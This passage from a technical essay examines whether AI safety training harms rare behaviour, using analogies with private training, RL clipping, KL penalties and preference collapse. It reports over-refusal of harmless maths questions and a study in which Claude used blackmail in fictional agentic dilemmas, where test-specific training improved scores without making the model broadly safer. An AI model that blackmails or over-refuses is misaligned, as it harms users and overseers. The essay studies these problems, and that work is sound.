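A safety-trained model can score worse on a reasoning test because it reasons worse or because it refuses to answer. The mathematics results above concern refusals. Xue and colleagues detected them by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and did not check whether the other answers were correct.

The size of the problem also depended on the training method. With reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a reward for acceptable responses, the same Llama model refused no mathematics questions, whichever harmless examples the training included. Llama 2, trained with a third method, refused 51% after training with generic examples and 1% with matched ones. Matched examples can therefore restore access to a model's reasoning ability, but these experiments do not show whether safety training damages the ability itself.

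Lu and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions and compared the probabilities of the possible answers, so refusals could not affect the scores. Adding their separate stage lowered scores on MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, by one or two points. On Llama 3, it lowered accuracy from 45% to 39% on one set of science questions and from 56% to 51% on another. On the larger Qwen model, accuracy on the second set rose from 51% to 59%.

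Both versions of each model had safety training, so the losses come from the remedy for over-refusal. Without scores for a model that had no safety training, we cannot tell how much the training itself lowered the scores. The results are also only averages over many questions. Feldman's theory suggests that rare facts would be easier to lose than common ones. Sorting the questions by how often their subjects appear in the training text could test this.

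### Uneven protection

Safety training can also protect some groups less than others. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models in English and Portuguese and compared 16 minority groups. The rate at which a single model resisted attempts to elicit harmful content varied by up to 42% depending on the group targeted. The differences appeared in both languages and were larger in larger models.

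This study measured the groups separately and found a result that an overall safety score would have hidden. The study is about the people harmful text targets, while the dialect studies are mostly about the people who write to the model. A group could suffer both harms if the model refuses harmless questions about it but still produces abuse against it.

The gap does not seem inevitable. When Brito and colleagues gave a small model further safety training, protection improved even for groups the training had not included.

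### Safety training that fits only the test

The same coverage problem affects how models behave in unfamiliar situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI system could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model misbehaved in 22% of them.

The team first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. However, training so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The test became less useful for finding problems because its results improved without the model becoming much safer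 in general.

A very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice, worked better. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the model's test results as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to the test, and the model did better in the audits. The quality of the advice was essential. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, the model still misbehaved in 19% of the dilemmas.

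The researchers attribute the original failures to gaps in the earlier safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations, while the dilemmas required the model to act on its own with software tools. In these unfamiliar situations, the model seems to have behaved like the AI characters in its pretraining text, which includes much science fiction. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

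The effect of safety examples also depends on what a model learned before them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical safety fine-tuning can end up with different values if they first train on different documents about how they should behave.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether good behaviour carries over to new kinds of situation, which average scores on familiar ones cannot show. But they did not measure whether the training made the model less capable on rare subjects or for particular groups of users. Their audits also cover a limited set of failures, and they say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

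## When a safety constraint would weaken rare behaviour

Some safety methods have harmed particular dialects or made models refuse harmless requests, but the studies that found this did not test whether the harm grows as a behaviour gets rarer. The reason to suspect that it might is an analogy with private training, which has three premises:

1. Private training harms rare cases because it caps each example's influence and adds noise that rare signals cannot average away. Developers who judge the model by its overall accuracy then miss the harm.
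2. Safety constraints share these features.
3. Rare but important behaviour, such as a good answer to someone in an unusual emergency, depends on a few training examples, much as recognizing a rare digit does.

If all three are true, safety constraints will weaken such behaviour and standard tests will not reveal it.

The digit experiments are good evidence for the first premise, although large batches, careful tuning and pretraining can remove much of the harm. The third premise holds for isolated facts, such as an uncommon drug interaction. But good conduct may carry over to new situations, as it did when Anthropic trained Claude to give ethical advice.

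The second premise is the weakest, because safety constraints differ so much from one another.

| Constraint | Does it cap the influence of rare examples? | Does it add noise? | Can an average hide the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on training text | It removes flagged examples completely and leaves the rest alone | No | Yes |
| Training to refuse | No, and developers can repeat rare examples | No | Yes |
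| Update limit in reinforcement learning | Yes, it limits how fast a rare response can become common | Not on purpose, but the model seldom samples rare responses | Yes |
| Penalty for leaving a reference model | It limits change, but in proportion to how common a behaviour is | No | Yes |
| One reward for mixed preferences | It gives small groups of raters little weight | Not on purpose, but raters make mistakes | Yes |

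A filter that keeps only what looks familiar can harm rare cases more than any cap. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports simulations in which a model trains repeatedly on its own output, selected by comparison with a reference sample. When new samples replaced the old ones, the smallest cluster in the data vanished at sample sizes of 100 and 300 and nearly vanished at 500. The cluster shrank less when the old data was kept. A filter for one dangerous subject instead removes text because of its content, however common that text is.

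### A limit on each update

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, and training makes the better ones more likely. Many systems limit how far one round of responses can change the model. For a token in a response with above-average reward, training maximizes

min(r, 1 + ε) × A

where r is the token's new probability divided by its old one, A is the response's advantage (how far its reward exceeds the average), and ε here is the clipping range, not a privacy budget. Once r passes 1 + ε, raising the probability further gains nothing.

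*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that with the usual ε of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one update. For a token with probability 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. In the paper's training runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

This resembles the clipping in DP-SGD, but the limit applies separately to each round, so the permitted increases compound. A token whose probability rises by 20% every round goes from 0.01 to 0.5 in 22 rounds. At the same rate, a token that starts a hundred times rarer, at 0.0001, takes 47 rounds, only about twice as long.

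Sampling is a bigger obstacle. In the DAPO experiments, the model wrote 16 responses to each question. A kind of response with probability 0.01 appears at least once among 16 about 15% of the time, and one with probability 0.0001 about 0.16% of the time. If a kind of response does not appear, training has no example of it to reinforce.

Rare responses can also fall much faster than they can rise. Suppose a common token's probability rises from 0.9 to 0.99, a 10% increase, which the limit allows. The combined probability of all other tokens then falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A rare token can therefore lose 90% of its probability in one round, even though it could have gained at most 20%.

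The DAPO team raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one unchanged, because loosening the lower limit would push some probabilities to zero. The model's responses became more varied, and its score on a mathematics contest rose from 36% to 38%. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques, also describes clipping as suppressing low-probability tokens, but notes that the mechanism still lacks an in-depth analysis. These experiments used mathematics problems, and the limit is meant to keep training stable rather than safe. They show that a cap can suppress rare tokens, and that a developer can loosen it without giving up anything like a privacy guarantee.

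Training can widen the gap between common and rare responses even without a constraint. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.10 and another with probability 0.01. It samples the more common answer ten times as often, so that answer's score rises about ten times as fast. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) describes this effect for answers that earn equal rewards. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure comes from maximizing average reward, and the penalty that developers often add only opposes it. A constraint may reduce the harm here, unlike in private training, where the constraint causes it.

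### A penalty for leaving the reference model

That penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives response y, π_ref(y) is the probability under a fixed reference model, usually the model before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence is measured in nats.

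Suppose the reference model shows some behaviour with probability p, and training deletes it and scales up the probability of everything else in proportion. The divergence is −ln(1 − p), which is about 0.001 nats for a behaviour with probability 0.001. If β is 0.1, the penalty for deleting the behaviour is only about 0.0001 units of reward, which does little to prevent the deletion.

It would be wrong to conclude that the penalty favours deleting rare behaviour. The reward to be gained from deleting a behaviour also shrinks as the behaviour gets rarer. The model that best balances the two has a known formula, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use to compare any two responses:

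π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

ln(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) − ln(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) = (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β

R is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The left side of the second equation is the change in the log odds between two responses. This change depends on their rewards and on β but not on their reference probabilities, so rarity alone does not make it larger.

The next table shows what happens to three behaviours that each earn 0.2 less reward than the alternative, with β = 0.1.

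| Probability in reference model | Cost of deleting it (nats) | Probability after training | Factor by which odds fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 7.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0014 | 7.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.00014 | 7.4 |

Although the odds fall by the same factor, users would still see the first behaviour in about one response in eight, while the last would appear about once in 7,400 responses. It would probably not appear at all in a test with a few hundred prompts.

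When β is small, a small difference in reward can be enough to erase a behaviour. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which β is 0.001, a common setting, and a reward difference of 0.1 changes the odds between two responses by a factor of more than 10⁴³. If two responses have equal rewards, the penalty preserves their original odds at any strength.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that KL penalties prevent collapse, which seems to contradict this, but the proof shows only that every response the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. That probability could be 10⁻⁴³, which is so low that no user will ever see the response. GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether all good responses keep a high probability.

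Reversing the penalty to KL(π_ref‖π) makes it infinite when training removes a behaviour completely, but it is still under 0.004 nats when training makes a behaviour of probability 0.001 a hundred times rarer. GX-Chen and colleagues found that the strength of the penalty matters more than its direction.

These formulas describe the best possible model, which training may not reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with eight small models that choose each token based only on the previous one. During training, nearly all their outputs became valid, but their variety fell towards zero. The models moved further from the ideal distribution than simple alternatives of the same type did.

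Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, found a similar loss in larger models. They trained two families of language models on problems with checkable answers, using five standard methods, two of which penalised moving away from the reference model. With all five, training came to favour a single way of solving problems. The loss of rare strategies did show up in average accuracy, which dropped sharply, but only late in training. They also proved that a fixed penalty cannot prevent this narrowing if the best strategy's reward advantage is large enough compared with the penalty's weight, β.

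Rarity does matter directly if the reward itself favours common text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the response that a pretrained model considered more typical more helpful. If a reward model learns this taste, its reward includes an extra term α × ln π_ref(y), and the best model becomes

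π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true reward / β)

The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the pretrained model. With α = 0.57 and β = 1, two equally good responses that started at odds of 10 to 1 would end up at about 37 to 1. This is only an illustration, because the estimates used the average log probability per token, not the log probability of a whole response. Still, with this kind of bias, training would make rare responses even less likely relative to common ones of the same quality, which the penalty alone does not do.

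### One reward for people who disagree

Safety training often uses a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how a minority's preference can disappear, which it calls preference collapse. If 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% the other, an accurate reward model gives the first a slightly higher reward. A language model that maximizes this reward without a penalty will always give the first response.

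A penalty reduces the effect by an amount that depends on β. If the reference model is equally likely to give either response, the majority's choice ends up with a probability of 51% at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01.

The reference model can also outweigh the raters' preferences. At β = 1, the final odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. If 70% of raters prefer a response that the reference model produces only 1% of the time, the trained model will produce it about 2% of the time. So a majority's preference can vanish too. In tests on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, Xiao and colleagues found that the reference model often gave one of two responses nearly all the probability, possibly because the responses differed in length.

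Their remedy replaces most of the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, designed to make the model's preferences match the reward model's. At β = 1, this reduced the mismatch by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, credits this research with showing that collapse harms underrepresented groups most, but the experiments compared preferences between pairs of responses and did not identify groups of people. Matching is also a questionable goal for safety, because a developer does not want a model to give a dangerous answer 10% of the time just because 10% of raters prefer it.

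Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes. They trained one reward model on both groups' choices and varied the ratio between the groups. They then used that reward model to train a language model and measured how often each group preferred its answers to the original model's.

| Majority to minority | Reward model accuracy: majority (%) | Reward model accuracy: minority (%) | Answers preferred: majority (%) | Answers preferred: minority (%) |
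|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 57.8 | 44.0 |
| 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 54.8 | 48.0 |
| 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 55.1 | 45.1 |

For every unequal ratio, the minority preferred the new model's answers less than half the time, so training may have made the model worse for them. However, these figures come from only 50 test prompts, so their standard errors are about seven percentage points.

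Most of the reward model's loss of accuracy on the minority occurred when the ratio went from 1:1 to 2:1. Making the minority five times rarer after that reduced accuracy much less. In the digit experiments, by contrast, the harm kept growing as examples became scarce. The results probably differ because the two simulated groups have conflicting preferences, so a reward that fits one is often wrong for the other. Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem fits this explanation. Its lower limit on the reward's error for a group is proportional to how distinctive the group's preferences are, multiplied by one minus the group's share of the population. Shrinking a group from half the population to a tenth less than doubles this limit.

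One alternative is to learn a separate reward for each group and train the language model to maximize the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. In tests with simulated users, the minority preferred the new model's answers 60% of the time and the majority 57.5%. The method doesn't need group labels because it sorts users by their choices, and it sorted all the simulated users correctly. Real people's preferences overlap more, so sorting them would be harder. A developer would also have to decide which groups to protect, since a group that wants dangerous answers would otherwise get the same protection.

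### Where the analogy breaks down

Differential privacy must limit the influence of every example, because any record might belong to someone who needs protection. Safety training targets behaviour the developer has chosen. It can also harm other behaviour that resembles the target, as over-refusal shows, but this harm depends more on similarity to the target than on rarity.

Safety training also adds no deliberate noise. Random sampling and raters' mistakes make its gradients noisy, but a developer can reduce that noise by collecting more responses and ratings. Reducing the noise in DP-SGD, by contrast, uses up the privacy budget.

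Repeating rare examples is another option that private training restricts. *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much the privacy guarantee weakens when minority examples are copied before private training. If a dataset has 950 majority and 50 minority examples, balancing it takes 18 extra copies of each minority example. This multiplies ε by 19, so a strong guarantee of ε = 1 becomes a nearly meaningless ε = 19. In safety training, 18 extra copies take more computing time and may cause overfitting, but they don't break any guarantee.

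Developers can also reward rare behaviour directly. GX-Chen and colleagues gave each good response a bonus of β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it was than the most common good response. In theory this makes all good responses equally likely, and in their experiments it improved both quality and variety.

Finally, a model may first learn a rare behaviour through safety training. Web text contains few examples of an assistant declining a dangerous request and offering safe help instead. In that case, weakening the safety constraint would weaken the rare behaviour. Reinforcement learning also does not necessarily damage what a model already knows. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that this method can improve one kind of response without changing others, and so may cause less forgetting than training on fixed examples.

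Being able to repeat examples does not solve the problem of coverage. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to preserve a model's good behaviour while training it on something else. In one experiment they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which also made it behave badly on unrelated questions. They had about 300 examples of good behaviour to keep the bad behaviour from spreading.

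Mixing these examples into the training data did not help. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the main task. A KL penalty applied to the examples of good behaviour gave a better trade-off, as did a method that trains on pairs of good and bad answers. In a second experiment, a small model that learned arithmetic from data in which users always proposed correct answers began to agree with wrong answers too. The KL penalty again looked promising, though results varied widely between the six training runs. In both experiments the training data had an obvious flaw, and subtler flaws might be harder to counter.

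The arithmetic of the penalty suggests why it worked. A behaviour can be rare because the model seldom chooses it or because the situation that calls for it seldom arises. Suppose a model behaves well 90% of the time in a situation that makes up 0.1% of prompts. Deleting the good behaviour adds 2.3 nats to the penalty on those prompts, but only 0.0023 nats to the average over all prompts. If the developer collects enough of these prompts to make up a quarter of those used to calculate the penalty, the average increase is about 0.6 nats. The penalty then protects the behaviour, but only in situations the developer thought to include.

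How far protection extends beyond those situations depends on their content. Azarbal and colleagues taught a model a colour rule for seven categories of words, then reversed the rule for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding one word from another category to the training data mostly restored accuracy on that word alone. Adding five words often restored accuracy on other categories too, but words about negative emotions were the slowest to recover, probably because they are similar to the words whose rule had changed. Rare behaviour may therefore be most at risk when it closely resembles what the developer is trying to change.

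### What averages hide

Accuracy on the rare 8s fell from 97% to 77%. The same fall in a group that makes up 1% of a test set would lower overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. If the model gets 95% of 10,000 test cases right, the standard error is also about 0.2 points, so the drop would look like chance.

Testing the rare cases separately helps only if there are enough of them. Suppose a model fails at some kind of task with probability p. It will get through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. A perfect score is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as this:

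| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures among 10 million such requests. The trials must also be independent and representative, because a thousand rewordings of one question provide little evidence about how a model handles other questions.

A small test set can also hide a difference between two models. If a constraint raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 1%, the constrained model still has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 100 cases. A developer needs about 750 rare cases for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 97% to 94% at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 97% to 77%, about 40 are enough. If a group is 1% of the data, a developer would have to sample about 75,000 examples at random to find 750 cases, so it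 is better to search for rare cases deliberately.

### A practical test

These considerations suggest an experiment that could show whether a particular safety constraint harms rare behaviour because it is rare:

1. Train matched models with and without the constraint. They should have the same starting point, data, number of steps and quality of tuning, and each version needs several runs, because results vary by chance. If the constraint is a filter, replace the removed text with other text so that the amount stays the same.
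2. Choose the rare cases before seeing any results, and define them by how often similar cases appear in the training data. Choosing cases that the constrained model failed would guarantee an apparent harm.
3. Add common cases that the unconstrained model finds equally difficult. Otherwise the test cannot separate rarity from difficulty. Include rare cases that resemble the target of the constraint and rare cases that do not.
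4. Vary the strength of the constraint over at least three settings, in addition to none.
5. At each strength s, calculate the extra harm to rare cases:

extra harm = [rare accuracy at 0 − rare accuracy at s] − [common accuracy at 0 − common accuracy at s]

This is the difference between two groups' privacy costs, with a safety constraint in place of privacy.

If the analogy holds, the extra harm should grow with the strength of the constraint and be largest for the rarest cases. If the constraint harms rare and common cases equally, rarity does not explain the harm. If the full harm appears even at the weakest setting, something else in the training probably caused it, as with the X-ray models that failed even when the privacy noise was slight.

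*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares two versions of a mathematics model that differ in the upper limit on updates, 0.2 and 0.28. The stricter limit changed the model's predictions for fewer tokens, but changed those predictions more. A single measure of change is therefore not enough, since the number of changed tokens alone would make the stricter limit seem gentler. The comparison did not measure accuracy on rare cases, but the same two models could be used to test it.

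The experiment should also distinguish lost abilities from hidden ones. Developers can count refusals separately from wrong answers and try prompts that ask for the missing behaviour. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for five responses with their probabilities instead of one response. In creative writing, this recovered about two-thirds of the variety that the model had before post-training. Huang and colleagues used prompts to look for missing ways of solving problems and found that these became harder to elicit as training went on. A developer may be able to restore a rare behaviour with little effort if a different prompt brings it back, but if no prompt does, the model probably needs more training on it.
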